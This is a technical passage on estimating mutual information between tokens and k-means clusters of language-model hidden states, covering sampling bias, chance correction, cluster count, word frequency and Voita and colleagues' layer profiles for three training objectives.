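In a model's lower layers, states of the same type lie close together. In the extreme case, every cluster contains a single type and only 10,000 of the 10 million cells can be occupied. The formula then gives −999/2N, a tiny negative number. Paninski points out that the plug-in estimate can be too low in this way, contrary to a common belief that it is always too high. In higher layers, context may scatter each type over many clusters, so more cells are occupied and the upward error grows.

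Four invented layers show how large the effect can be. Each has 1,000 equally frequent types, 10,000 clusters of equal size and 5 million occurrences, and all the types that can appear in a given cluster are equally likely there. The estimates use Paninski's formula for the table and the simple formula for its margins.

| Types per cluster | True I(T;C), bits | Expected estimate, bits | Error, bits |
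|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.97 | 9.97 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 3.32 | 3.47 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.83 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Between the second layer and the fourth, the true value falls by 3.32 bits and the estimate by 2.02. The error is largest where the least information remains, which flattens the lower part of the curve. If the same K and N are used at every layer, a published estimate is therefore more likely to understate the fall in mutual information than to overstate it.

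### Shuffled labels and adjusted mutual information

The most direct check is to shuffle the token labels at random, keep the cluster numbers fixed, and recompute the estimate. Shuffling destroys any relation between token and cluster but preserves how often each token type occurs and how large each cluster is. The average estimate over several shuffles is the chance level. Each shuffle requires recounting the token-cluster pairs but not rerunning k-means.

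We can work through the table from the previous section, with cells of 3, 1, 1 and 3, by hand. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight occurrences go into cluster 1.

| Occurrences of A in cluster 1 | Ways | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 or 3 | 32 | 0.189 |
| 2 | 36 | 0 |

The average is (2 × 1 + 32 × 0.189 + 36 × 0) / 70 = 0.115 bits, so chance accounts for 0.115 of the observed 0.189 bits. The simple formula gives 0.090, which is fairly close for only eight occurrences.

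Vinh and colleagues derived this average exactly for tables of any size. Let aₜ be the number of occurrences of type t and b_c the size of cluster c. For each cell, the calculation goes through every count n the cell could have after shuffling, weights (n/N) log(Nn / aₜb_c) by the probability of that count, and adds up the results. They then defined adjusted mutual information as

AMI = (I − chance level) / (maximum − chance level).

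Adjusted mutual information (AMI) equals 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for unrelated groupings. For the small table, taking the maximum as 1 bit, AMI is (0.189 − 0.115) / (1 − 0.115), or about 0.08. When Vinh and colleagues repeated their random-assignment experiments with AMI, the averages stayed close to zero at every K.

Suggested choices for the maximum in AMI include the larger of the two entropies, their mean, and the square root of their product. For token identity, H(T) is the natural choice, for the same reason as in ordinary normalisation. In the first invented layer, AMI is 1 with H(T) as the maximum, 0.84 with the mean of the two entropies, and 0.72 with H(C), the larger entropy.

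The exact calculation is slow for large tables. *Pairwise Adjusted Mutual Information* (2021) gives the number of steps as roughly the number of samples times the larger number of groups, which is on the order of 50 billion steps per layer for 5 million occurrences and 10,000 clusters. A few random shuffles take much less computation and give nearly the same answer, because the average runs over millions of cells.

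The correction has a weakness when the table is neither perfect nor random. The chance level depends only on the frequencies of the types and the sizes of the clusters, so it may be almost the same at every layer, while the actual error is not. In the four invented layers it is 1.45 bits throughout:

| Types per cluster | True share of H(T) | Plug-in estimate / H(T) | AMI, maximum H(T) |
|---|---|---|---|
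| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

AMI is right at both ends and too low in between. With 100 types per cluster, the uncorrected ratio is closer to the true value than AMI is. AMI can't undo the flattening either, because it applies the same subtraction and rescaling at every layer here. Subtracting 1.45 bits from each estimate without rescaling would be even worse, because the first layer would appear to have lost 1.45 bits of token identity that its clusters retain in full.

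Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman raise the related objection that the great majority of tables with the same group sizes are nearly uniform, so an average over shuffles mostly reflects tables that look nothing like real ones. They prefer reduced mutual information, which subtracts the information needed to describe the table itself and allows for tables concentrated in few cells. When every object has its own group, the table already specifies the whole answer, and the reduced measure is correctly zero. They also provide a Python package that computes it. In their tests, though, adjusted and reduced mutual information gave fairly similar results.

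The shuffled value is most useful for identifying token estimates that chance could explain, since an estimate close to it is no evidence of token identity. When an estimate is far above the shuffled value, most of it is real, but the exact correction remains uncertain.

### How the divisor can change the winner

Jerdee and colleagues tested six algorithms that find communities in networks, meaning groups of nodes with many links among themselves. They generated artificial networks with known communities, ran each algorithm on them, and scored it by the mutual information between the communities it found and the true ones. The communities an algorithm finds correspond to k-means clusters, and the true communities to token types.

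They compared plain, adjusted and reduced mutual information, each with a symmetric and an asymmetric divisor, for six scores in total. For plain mutual information, the symmetric divisor is the mean of the two entropies. The asymmetric divisor depends only on the true grouping, as H(T) does.

Which of the three best algorithms ranked first depended on the score, except on large networks with clear communities, where InfoMap ranked first under all six scores. On smaller or more mixed networks, the top algorithm was one of two versions of a method called modularity maximisation, one of which split networks into far too many communities. Plain mutual information with the symmetric divisor mostly ranked that version higher, while reduced mutual information with the asymmetric divisor ranked the other higher. In networks whose communities were too weak to detect, most of the scores were negative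 for every algorithm, but the plain symmetric score still indicated that the over-splitting version had found structure.

A symmetric divisor can also reverse a ranking on its own, because it includes the entropy of the grouping under test. Jerdee and colleagues construct two candidate groupings. The first shares more information with the true grouping, but the second has lower entropy, so the symmetric ratio ranks it higher. A divisor based only on the true grouping always preserves the order.

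That supports dividing by H(T), but plain mutual information divided by the entropy of the true grouping did even worse in these tests than the symmetric version. The symmetric divisor penalises groupings with high entropy, which incidentally offsets some of the reward for having too many groups. Dividing by H(T) removes this penalty, so studies that use it, including those that compare values of K, need to deal with the sampling error separately.

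By default, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.normalized_mutual_info_score* divides the mutual information by the mean of the two entropies. It does not adjust for chance.

### Better estimators and held-out counts

An analyst can also try to correct the entropies instead of comparing the estimate with chance. The oldest correction, from Miller and Madow, adds (m − 1)/2N to each entropy, where m is the number of occupied cells. In a sparse table, this leaves out all the cells that could have been occupied but were not. For equally likely cells averaging half an occurrence each, the table's entropy is 1.01 nats too low, and by Paninski's formulas the correction restores only 0.39 nats. The jackknife, which recomputes the entropy with each occurrence left out in turn and extrapolates, still leaves an error of 0.29 nats.

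Paninski proposed an entropy estimator that minimises an upper bound on the worst error. In one test with 50 samples and 200 cells, its largest error was about half the jackknife's and a fifth of the plug-in estimate's. He also proved that when the number of samples grows sufficiently more slowly than the number of cells, no estimator is guaranteed to converge to the true entropy.

Another option is the NSB estimator, named after Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek. It averages over many possible distributions, weighted so that no entropy value is strongly favoured in advance. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a measurement similar to the one for tokens. They took 5,640 images in 47 texture classes, grouped them into 47 clusters at each of five layers in 12 image-recognition networks, and computed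 the mutual information between class and cluster. The highest values were about 2.7 bits out of a possible 5.5. Their tables had an average of 2.6 images per cell, so clusters unrelated to class would have scored only about 0.3 bits even without correction. Their result doesn't establish that NSB would work in the harder case of a table with 10 million cells and an average of half an occurrence per cell.

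Held-out data provide a check with fewer assumptions. The analyst has to split the occurrences to be counted into two halves, because the count table can still be sparse even when the cluster centres are fitted on separate text, as in the previous section. They use the first half to estimate the probability of each type in each cluster, adding a small amount to every count so that no probability is zero. For every occurrence in the second half, they look up the probability of its type given its cluster, then average −log₂ of these probabilities. On average the result can't be lower than the true H(T|C), because no estimated probabilities predict better than the true ones. Subtracting it from H(T) therefore gives a value that tends to be too low, while the plug-in estimate tends to be too high in a sparse table. A small gap between the two values means the table has enough counts, and a large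 gap shows how uncertain the measurement is.

A quicker check is to recompute the estimate from a random half of the occurrences, keeping the same cluster centres. When counts are plentiful, the error is inversely proportional to the sample size, so it doubles in the half sample, and twice the full estimate minus the half-sample estimate removes most of it. In a sparse table, the error less than doubles, so this correction removes less of it. For unrelated tokens and clusters with an average of half an occurrence per cell, about 0.67 bits of the 1.45-bit error would remain.

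The simplest way to lower the chance level is to count more occurrences. Once the centres are fixed, the program can run new text through the model, assign each state to its nearest centre, add one to the matching cell of the table and discard the state, so storage doesn't limit the number of occurrences. With 1,000 types and 10,000 clusters, fifty million occurrences would give an average of five per cell and reduce the chance level from 1.45 to 0.15 bits.

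### Choosing K and reporting the result

K needs to be large enough for the clusters to separate the types and small enough for the counts to fill the table. The lower limit is the number of types, and several clusters per type are better, since the states of one type may form several groups. For the upper limit, decide how large a chance level is tolerable. If that is ε nats, then

K ≤ 2Nε / types.

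With 5 million occurrences, 1,000 types and a tolerance of 0.1 nats, K can be at most 1,000, or one cluster per type. Using 10,000 clusters at the same tolerance requires 50 million occurrences. If that is too many, the analyst can use fewer types instead. With 300 types, 5 million occurrences allow about 3,300 clusters, or eleven per type. The rule is conservative because it assumes that every cell can be occupied. If token frequencies are very unequal, the analyst should also run a check with shuffled labels.

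Within these limits, the held-out estimate can guide the choice of K. As K grows, the held-out estimate rises while the new clusters separate real groups of tokens, then levels off or falls once they mainly divide up noise, whereas the plug-in estimate keeps rising. A sensible K is near the point where the held-out estimate stops rising at most layers, and the same K should be used for every layer.

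A conclusion about the shape of a profile should also hold at half and twice the chosen K, and with half the occurrences. Cong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did part of this check for a speech model in *GenerTTS*, computing the normalised score with 200, 500 and 1,000 clusters at all 13 layers before choosing the ninth for its relatively high values. N has to vary too, because raising K with a fixed sample both allows finer distinctions and leaves fewer occurrences per cluster, and a sweep over K alone can't separate the two effects.

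Researchers who publish an estimate should report the number of token types, the number of clusters K, the number of occurrences counted, and whether the cluster centres were fitted to the same data. They should also give H(T), the unit, and any divisor applied to the estimate. For each layer, they should report the uncorrected estimate, the chance level from shuffled labels, and the number of occupied cells. If the table has fewer than about five occurrences per cell, they should include the held-out estimate as well. If they report an adjusted score, they should give the maximum used to calculate it.

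## How word frequency changes the result

The choice of tokens sets the largest value the estimate can take, because I(T;C) cannot exceed H(T). For 1,000 equally frequent types, H(T) is 9.97 bits. Word frequencies in real text are far less even, and are commonly approximated by Zipf's law. Under this law, frequency is proportional to 1/rank, so the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common, and the 1,000 most frequent types have an entropy of 7.49 bits.

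An estimate of 7.49 bits would mean that the clusters identify every token in the 1/rank sample, but it would be only 75% of H(T) in the equal-frequency sample. Raw values from different samples are therefore not comparable, even for the same layer of the same model. This can happen within a single study. Voita and colleagues filtered their sample when comparing the current token with the next one, which changed the token frequencies and therefore H(T), so the levels of those curves can't be compared with the levels of the curves from the unfiltered sample.

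### What each token contributes

Mutual information is an average over tokens, which makes it possible to see where the bits come from:

I(T;C) = Σₜ p(t) Dₜ, where Dₜ = Σ_c p(c|t) log₂ [p(c|t) / p(c)].

Dₜ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p(C|t) from p(C). It measures how much the distribution of token t's occurrences over the clusters differs from the distribution of all occurrences. Dₜ is zero when the two distributions are the same.

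Dₜ also has a maximum, log₂ 1/p(t), which it reaches when t shares no cluster with any other type. A cluster has at least as many occurrences in total as it has of t, so p(c) is at least p(t)p(c|t), and the ratio inside the logarithm is at most 1/p(t). At this maximum, t contributes p(t) log₂ 1/p(t) to the estimate. Over all types, these maximum contributions sum to H(T).

A token that makes up 10% of occurrences can contribute up to 0.33 bits. One that makes up 0.01% can contribute only 0.0013 bits. Identifying the rare token removes more uncertainty each time it occurs, 13.3 bits against 3.3, but it occurs a thousand times less often. For 1,000 types with 1/rank frequencies, the contributions add up as follows:

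| Frequency rank | Share of occurrences | Largest contribution (bits) | Share of H(T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 39% | 1.66 | 22% |
| 11–100 | 30% | 2.39 | 32% |
| 101–500 | 21% | 2.30 | 31% |
| 501–1,000 | 9% | 1.14 | 15% |

Suppose a layer separates the 500 most frequent types perfectly but mixes the other 500 together, so that the clusters don't distinguish them from each other. The estimate falls by only 0.83 bits, and the normalised score is still 0.89. The loss is smaller than the 1.14 bits in the table because the clusters still show that a token belongs to the rarer half. A layer can therefore score high even if it completely fails to identify half of the types.

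### Why common tokens get more clusters

K-means adds its own frequency effect. It looks for the centres that minimise the mean squared distance between each vector and its nearest centre. *e-means* (Bessa, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026) gives this objective for both the classical algorithm and the faster mini-batch version it introduces. Every occurrence counts equally in that mean, so a type with a thousand times as many occurrences has a thousand times the weight in determining where the centres go.

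The trade-off can be worked out for a single extra centre. If two groups of n₁ and n₂ vectors have means a distance d apart, giving them separate centres instead of a shared one reduces the total squared distance by

n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × d².

In a sample of 5 million occurrences of 1,000 types with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, the most common type has about 668,000 occurrences and the least common about 668. Separating two types that have 668 occurrences each, and whose means are a distance d apart, reduces the total squared distance from vectors to their cluster means by 334 d². If the most common type already has 100 clusters of 6,680 vectors each, splitting one of them into equal halves whose means are a distance s apart reduces the total by 1,670 s², which is the larger reduction whenever s is greater than about 0.45 d. K-means can therefore put two uses of "the" in separate clusters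 while leaving two rare words in the same cluster, even when the rare words are twice as far apart.

Splitting a cluster that contains only "the" leaves the mutual information I(T;C) unchanged, whereas separating two rare types that share a cluster would raise it.

The imbalance may also grow with depth, as context moves the hidden states of a type's occurrences apart. In two of Voita and colleagues' three models, frequent tokens changed more between layers than rare ones. Frequent tokens may therefore need more centres in higher layers, leaving fewer for the rest. Part of a fall in estimated mutual information across layers could then come from k-means merging rare types whose hidden states remain distinct.

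*Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a speech-recognition paper, describes the general problem as the "uniform effect" of k-means and attributes the finding to Xiong and colleagues (2006). K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, and the centres of small groups drift into the regions of large ones. Using more clusters can help. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) gives a two-dimensional example with one large group and two small ones. With three clusters, k-means put some of the large group's points in with the small groups. With six, it gave each small group its own cluster and split the large group into four, without mixing the groups. This is a further reason to use several clusters per type.

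The result also depends on the starting centres. If the algorithm picks them at random from the occurrences, it picks common types most often. With 1/rank frequencies, 1,000 random starting centres would include at least one occurrence of only about 330 of the 1,000 types, and 10,000 would include about 910. Choosing the starting centres with k-means++ reduces this problem.

Mini-batch programs may later undo a good initial placement of centres by moving those that attract few vectors. Weiss (2026), in *Small Is Not Dead*, tested one such rule from the e-means software. Every five batches, the rule removes any centre whose running count is below a tenth of the average and uses it to split a large cluster. On artificial data with three small, distant groups, k-means++ gave each group a centre in all ten runs, but the rule had removed all three centres by the end of every run. Weiss proposes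 removing a small cluster only if its centre is close to another one or if it has received no vectors for two passes through the data.

On the collections of embedding vectors that Weiss tried, the distance condition never prevented a removal, which suggests that small clusters there were mostly redundant. This may not hold for the hidden states of rare tokens. With an average of 500 vectors per cluster, as in Voita and colleagues' study, the rule could remove a type's only cluster if it has fewer than about 50 vectors. No type in the 1/rank example is that rare, but longer lists would include many that are. Bessa and colleagues' paper describes a different rule, which estimates how much removing each centre would raise the error and moves the centres with the lowest estimates.

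In scikit-learn, mini-batch k-means can reassign a centre whose count is below a certain fraction of the largest count. The setting *reassignment_ratio* controls this fraction, which is 0.01 by default. If the largest cluster had 100,000 vectors, centres with fewer than 1,000 would be eligible, including one that covered the rarest type in the example. The setting is worth checking when an analysis concerns rare tokens.

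### Two word lists for the same classifiers

Tutek and Šnajder provide the most direct evidence of how the word list affects the estimate, because they scored the same models on two lists. Their models were text classifiers built on a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions and keeps a memory of what it has read. Each classifier chooses between two labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. It weights the hidden states with attention, adds them up, and uses the sum to choose the label.

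People often take a large attention weight as a sign that the word at that position was important. This assumes that the hidden state is still largely about that word. Tutek and Šnajder suspected otherwise, since training for classification gives the network no reason to preserve information about individual words. They compared the ordinary, or base, model with modified versions meant to keep each hidden state close to its input:

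- The residual model adds the word's embedding to its hidden state.
- The tying model has a training penalty proportional to the squared distance between the hidden state and the embedding.
- The MLM model learns to restore hidden words alongside the classification task.

These are the mutual information scores on the frequent words and on the random sample, which favours rarer ones. They are for the models with additive attention, one of the two attention types in the study:

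| Dataset | Word list | Base | Residual | Tying | MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews, single sentences) | frequent | 2.32 | 5.06 | 4.87 | 3.66 |
| | random | 2.44 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 3.81 |
| AG News | frequent | 1.94 | 5.47 | 4.08 | 3.85 |
| | random | 2.08 | 4.52 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| 20 Newsgroups | frequent | 1.57 | 4.35 | 3.99 | 3.68 |
| | random | 1.83 | 3.84 | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | frequent | 2.46 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 3.73 |
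| | random | 2.68 | 4.37 | 4.43 | 3.89 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | frequent | 3.71 | 5.25 | 4.24 | 4.02 |
| | random | 3.78 | 4.48 | 3.95 | 3.92 |

Within every dataset, the four models rank in the same order on both lists, with the base model last. The conclusion that the modifications preserve more about the input therefore holds for both lists, but the size of the difference changes. On SST, the residual model's lead over the base model shrinks from 2.74 to 1.85, and on Anemia it shrinks by more than half. The MLM model's lead is steadier, and on SST it grows slightly, from 1.34 to 1.37.

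Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the words, and the random list's lower entropy could account for much of the drop in scores. The random list includes nearly all the most common words but also hundreds that rarely occur, so its frequencies are more uneven. If the frequencies of the 17,310 words in SST were proportional to 1/rank, the random list would have an entropy of about 6.3 bits, 16% less than the frequent list's 7.5 bits. Across the five datasets, the residual model's scores are 12% to 17% lower on the random list.

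The base model's scores rise by 2% to 17% on the random list, even though the ceiling, H(T), has probably dropped. The base model would therefore retain a noticeably larger share of H(T) on that list, and this share would rise by more than the raw scores do. Tutek and Šnajder do not report the entropy of either list, so nobody can calculate the exact shares from the published scores.

Tutek and Šnajder also do not state which logarithm they used, so the scores could be in bits or nats. The maximum for 1,000 clusters does not settle this, because every score is below both 9.97 bits and 6.91 nats. Nats seem likelier, because Tutek and Šnajder regard the residual scores as close to the best realistically obtainable. On SST these scores are 5.06 and 4.29, close to the 1/rank ceilings of 5.19 and 4.36 nats. If the scores were in bits, they would be only about two thirds of the ceilings.

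The label in this study is the cluster number of the word's embedding, so words that share an embedding cluster count as one, which usually lowers the true mutual information. The two lists may differ in how many words share clusters. Tutek and Šnajder apparently clustered embeddings and hidden states separately. (They also tested a model that appends the embedding to the hidden state, but gave no mutual information for it because the resulting vectors are longer than the embeddings. With separate clusterings, the difference in length would not have prevented the calculation.)

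The base model's score of 2.32 on SST needs particular caution because, if it is in nats, chance could account for more than half of it. The dataset has fewer than 10,000 sentences with an average length of 17 words, so at most about 160,000 word occurrences are spread over a table with a million cells. The chance level would be about 1.3 nats if word frequencies were proportional to 1/rank, each word had its own embedding cluster, and the clusters of hidden states were equal in size.

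Retaining more of the input reduced the classifiers' accuracy only slightly. On SST, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 84.2 for the base model, 83.5 with tying and 82.8 with MLM. When Tutek and Šnajder replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones, the base model lost 2.8 points, the tying model 7.0 and the MLM model 5.9. The modified models depended more on which positions received attention, as expected if their hidden states differed more from word to word.

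### Balancing, bands and per-token scores

The simplest way to weight all types equally is to use the same number of occurrences of each, so that common types don't have more influence on the k-means clusters. *Individual-heterogeneous sub-Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026) supports this with simulations of 200 points in three groups, in which k-means misclassified fewer points as the group sizes became more equal.

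Balancing keeps only as many occurrences of each type as the rarest type has. In the 1/rank example with 5 million occurrences, that is 668 per type, which leaves 668,000 occurrences, or 13% of the data. The rule from the previous section would then allow only about 130 clusters for 1,000 types at a tolerance of 0.1 nats. Collecting 5,000 occurrences of every type would require text with about 37 million occurrences of the listed types.

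One option, used by Pasad and colleagues, is to balance word frequencies only when fitting the cluster centres, so that no data is discarded from the count. Their stated maximum of 6.2 for words is right only if the 500 words are also equally frequent in the counted data. If they aren't, the true maximum was lower.

An analyst who wants equal weights in the estimate as well can compute p(c|t) from all occurrences of each type, then set every p(t) to 1/1,000. The estimate then measures the information about a type chosen at random from the list, whereas with natural frequencies it measures the information about a token at a random position in ordinary text. Equal weights are more useful for asking whether a layer distinguishes the vocabulary.

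Bessa and colleagues offer a variant of their algorithm that makes all clusters nearly the same size, but the sample still needs to be balanced. At 500 vectors per cluster, a type with 100 occurrences would have to share a cluster with other types, while the most common type would fill more than 1,300 clusters.

Frequency bands keep the natural counts but show which types are responsible for a change. The analyst divides the list by rank, for instance into the four bands in the table above, and computes the mutual information within each. If B is the band a token belongs to, the whole estimate splits up exactly:

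I(T;C) = I(B;C) + Σ_b p(b) I(T;C | B = b).

The first term is the information about the token's frequency band, and the rest is the information about the token within its band. If the estimate drops from one layer to another, this breakdown shows whether the drop comes from common or rare tokens. Each band needs its own ceiling and chance level.

Word frequency also affects scores for individual tokens. Dividing Dₜ by its maximum, log₂ 1/p(t), gives 1 for a token that shares its clusters with no other token and 0 for one spread across clusters like the rest of the text. Rare tokens can score well above 0 by chance, because a few occurrences can't cover thousands of clusters evenly. With 5 million occurrences in total and 10,000 equal-sized clusters unrelated to the tokens, the most common token on the 1/rank list would score 0.004 on average and the least common 0.31. Comparing the two without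 a chance level for each would suggest that the layer retained rare tokens much better.

Dividing by H(T) is the easiest method and puts samples with different ceilings on one scale, but it does not give tokens equal weight. The ratio I(T;C)/H(T) is the average of the individual token scores, weighted by p(t) log₂ 1/p(t), so common tokens still dominate. Two lists can also have different ratios just because one contains more types that the layer separates poorly.

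For most purposes, it is best to fit the cluster centres on an equal number of examples of each token type, compute the counts on natural text, and report both the overall ratio and the results for each frequency band. If the layer profile has the same shape in every band, frequency is unlikely to explain that shape.

Voita and colleagues made a related check using nearest neighbours instead of mutual information. They randomly chose 100 of the 5,000 most frequent token types and took 1,000 occurrences of each. They combined each type's hidden states with 9,000 from the ten types with the most similar embeddings, then measured how many of a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same type. The curves across layers closely resembled those from mutual information. This method uses neither k-means nor natural frequencies, so neither is likely to have produced the main shape of the profiles.

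### What the 1,000 most frequent types leave out

A list of 1,000 types covers 3.1% of a vocabulary of 32,000 and 0.5% of the 201,088 entries for gpt-oss. It covers much more of the text, but a large part is still missing. With 1/rank frequencies over the whole vocabulary, the calculation gives:

| Vocabulary size | Text covered by the top 1,000 | H(T) of the top 1,000 (bits) | Entropy among the omitted types (bits) | Types needed to cover 90% of text |
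|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 68% | 7.5 | 14.3 | 10,700 |
| 201,088 | 59% | 7.5 | 16.2 | 56,000 |

Real vocabularies do not follow the rule exactly, but the omitted types are clearly the ones whose identity takes the most bits to specify. The frequent types in English text are mostly punctuation, function words such as "of" and "was", and common word pieces, so the top 1,000 leaves out names, technical terms and most words of other languages. A result for the top 1,000 may not apply to these omitted types, because a function word depends heavily on its surroundings, while a rare name often carries information that the context cannot supply.

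The 1,000 most frequent types differ between models with different vocabularies, because a larger vocabulary can represent as a single token a word that a smaller one splits into several. A comparison between such models should use the same occurrences of words that are single tokens in both.

Extending the list soon becomes impractical. For the 56,000 types in the last row, ten clusters per type and a tolerance of 0.1 nats would require about 157 billion occurrences. A more practical approach is to draw several hundred types at random from each frequency band, collect equal numbers of occurrences, and measure each band separately.

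## Layer profiles under three training objectives

Voita and colleagues devised the measurement to find out how a Transformer's training task affects what its hidden states retain. They trained the same kind of network for three tasks and plotted the estimate at every layer. Information about the input token fell sharply in a language model and more gently in a translation encoder. In a masked language model, it fell at first, then recovered in the top two layers.

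### The three models

Each network had six layers, hidden states of 512 numbers, and eight attention heads (sets of attention weights computed in parallel) per layer. Voita and colleagues used the same training sentences and initial parameters for every task so that they could attribute differences between the curves to the task. They trained the models behind the published curves on 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, using only the English side for the LM and the MLM.

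In the MLM's training, 80% of the tokens selected for prediction became the mask symbol, 10% became random tokens and 10% stayed the same. For the translation model, Voita and colleagues analysed the encoder, which processes the English sentence. The decoder uses the encoder's states to generate the German sentence, but the states themselves predict nothing directly.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The MLM trained for a million steps, and the other two models trained until they converged. The LM can use only the tokens to the left, while the other two use the whole sentence. Its curve could therefore differ because of its context as well as its prediction target.

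### Information about the input token

For the first set of curves, all three models read unaltered text. Voita and colleagues had expected the fall in the LM's mutual information with token identity. Much of what distinguishes one token from another has little bearing on what comes next. For example, a sentence may continue in much the same way after "begin" as after "start". Retaining the exact word is more useful in the translation encoder, because the decoder will probably need it.

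The masked language model's (MLM's) curve surprised Voita et al. (2019) because it falls and then rises. They called the falling part context encoding and the rising part token reconstruction. In their account, the state first takes in information about the surrounding words and becomes more general. The top layers then recreate the specific token.

The proportions used in training suggest why an MLM would do this even when the input shows the correct token. Of the positions selected for prediction but not masked, half keep the correct token and half get a random one. Copying the input at these positions would therefore be wrong half the time, so the model does better if it checks the visible token against its context before predicting.

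### Information about the output token

On unaltered text, the MLM's input and output tokens are the same, so its curve cannot show whether a layer is retaining the input or predicting the output. Voita and colleagues therefore took a second set of measurements, with separate curves for the input and output tokens. For the MLM, they used only randomly replaced tokens, where the input and output both vary and usually differ.

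In both the LM and the MLM, information about the input fell from layer to layer while information about the output rose. The LM's first curve had shown only the fall in input information. Voita and colleagues concluded that both models first encode context and then predict the token, and that these two stages are more distinct in the MLM. The translation encoder has no output token, so it has only the input curve.

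In the LM, the starting vector already has some information about the output, because the current token narrows down the next one. At a randomly replaced position in the MLM, the starting vector has almost none, because the replacement was chosen without regard to the original token and the position in the sentence is only a faint clue. Almost everything the state later contains about the original token must therefore have come from other positions.

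The heights of the MLM's two curves are harder to compare. If the random tokens were drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, as is usual, the inputs on the list of 1,000 types are about equally frequent and have an entropy of nearly 10 bits. The outputs follow the frequencies of ordinary text, so their entropy is about 7.5 bits under the 1/rank rule. The state would therefore not retain equal shares of input and output identity where the curves cross.

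The sample may also have been small, because both tokens had to be among the 1,000 most frequent types. If replacements were drawn evenly from 32,000 types, about one position in 3,000 would qualify. One pass over 2.8 million sentences of 25 tokens would then yield about 22,000 occurrences, which is far too few for 10,000 clusters because each would get only about two. Repeating the random replacement on the same sentences would have produced more, but the study does not give the final count.

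### How one position can regain information

The rise in the MLM's first curve is compatible with the data-processing inequality, because each layer computes the state at one position from the states at many. Let h₁ be the state at the token's own position, R₁ the states at all other positions in the same layer, and h₂ the state at the token's position one layer up. Since h₁ and R₁ together determine h₂,

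I(T;h₂) ≤ I(T;h₁,R₁) = I(T;h₁) + I(T;R₁|h₁).

The last term is the information that the other positions can add to what the token's own state already contains, and it limits any rise. The whole layer has no such term because h₂ and R₂ both come from h₁ and R₁. Therefore I(T;h₂,R₂) ≤ I(T;h₁,R₁), and the total can only stay level or fall. Voita and colleagues point out that a curve like the MLM's would be impossible for entire layers, the subject of Tishby and Zaslavsky's theory.

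In the sentence "The dogs are barking", a lower layer's state at "are" might show only that the token is "is" or "are", with equal probability, which leaves one bit missing. The state at "dogs" indicates a plural. If attention brings that information to the position of "are", the state there gains the missing bit, although the layer as a whole gains no information.

Other positions can have information about a token for two reasons. First, words in a sentence constrain one another, as a subject constrains its verb. Second, other positions may have received the token's content through attention in a lower layer and can pass it back. The second cannot happen in an LM, because the positions to the token's left never receive anything from it, or at an MLM's masked or replaced positions, because the original token was not in the input.

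In *Mask More and Mask Later*, Liao, Thulke and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly information about the hidden tokens builds up at masked positions across layers. They used a 24-layer MLM trained with 40% of tokens selected for masking, and the same numbers of token types, occurrences and clusters as Voita and colleagues. Most of the information appeared within the first few layers, and the remaining layers gradually added more.

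Liao and colleagues also built models in which the first layers process only the visible tokens and the mask symbols join later. One layer after joining, the masked positions had about as much information about the hidden tokens as those in the ordinary model's last layer. This is probably because, as they suggest, the visible tokens' states were already well developed by then. The mutual information estimate is coarse, however, and the similar values do not show that the ordinary model predicted the hidden tokens better. Its perplexity on them was 7.8, against 9.3 and 9.5 for the two new designs. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits of uncertainty left in the prediction, so the ordinary model was ahead by about a quarter of a bit.

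### What makes the MLM curve rise

Liao and colleagues' result concerns hidden tokens. It does not explain why an MLM recovers a token that it can see. Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, tested this by changing how the training text was corrupted. They measured information about the input token in four MLMs:

- The baseline model had 40% of its tokens masked and predicted only those.
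- A second model also had to predict another 5% of tokens that were left unchanged.
- A third had 35% of its tokens masked and 5% replaced at random.
- The last used the same 80-10-10 mixture of masks, random tokens and unchanged tokens as Voita and colleagues.

All four models lost information about the input token in the earlier layers. Information recovered in the last few layers when training included predicting unchanged tokens, but not in the baseline. Random replacement sped up the information loss, presumably because it made the input less reliable.

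The rise therefore comes from training the model to predict a small share of unchanged tokens, and masked training alone does not produce it. When a model makes predictions only at masked positions, its top-layer state at a visible position doesn't have to identify the token there. Predicting unchanged tokens adds that requirement. These models followed a 24-layer design, so the recovery is also less likely to be peculiar to small networks.

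Wettig and colleagues' tests weaken one suggestion that Voita and colleagues drew from their curves. Voita and colleagues proposed that MLMs might be a better starting point than LMs for other language tasks, because an LM's top layers discard much about the current token and the past without having access to the future. If recovering the current token were important for those tasks, removing the recovery should lower performance, but it did not in these tests. After further training on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the baseline without the recovery reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for the model with extra unchanged tokens and 84.3% for the 80-10-10 mixture. The baseline was also ahead on three of the four other tasks in that comparison.

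### Checks that do not use mutual information

Voita and colleagues, citing Paninski, warned that mutual information is difficult to estimate from finite samples in high-dimensional spaces, and they used other methods for the rest of the study.

**Nearest neighbours.** The closest counterpart to the mutual information curves is the nearest-neighbour test described in the previous section, which pooled 1,000 states of each chosen word with 9,000 states of ten similar words. (The main text speaks of 100 chosen words, the appendix of 200 groups.)

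This design has a known chance level, since about 10% of the neighbours would match if a layer mixed the eleven words completely. It is also demanding because every competitor is a similar word, whereas the k-means estimate can rise by many bits just from separating commas from verbs. The MLM's fall and recovery appeared here too. Comparing the shapes of the models' profiles is safer than comparing their heights, since Voita and colleagues selected the competitors separately for each model.

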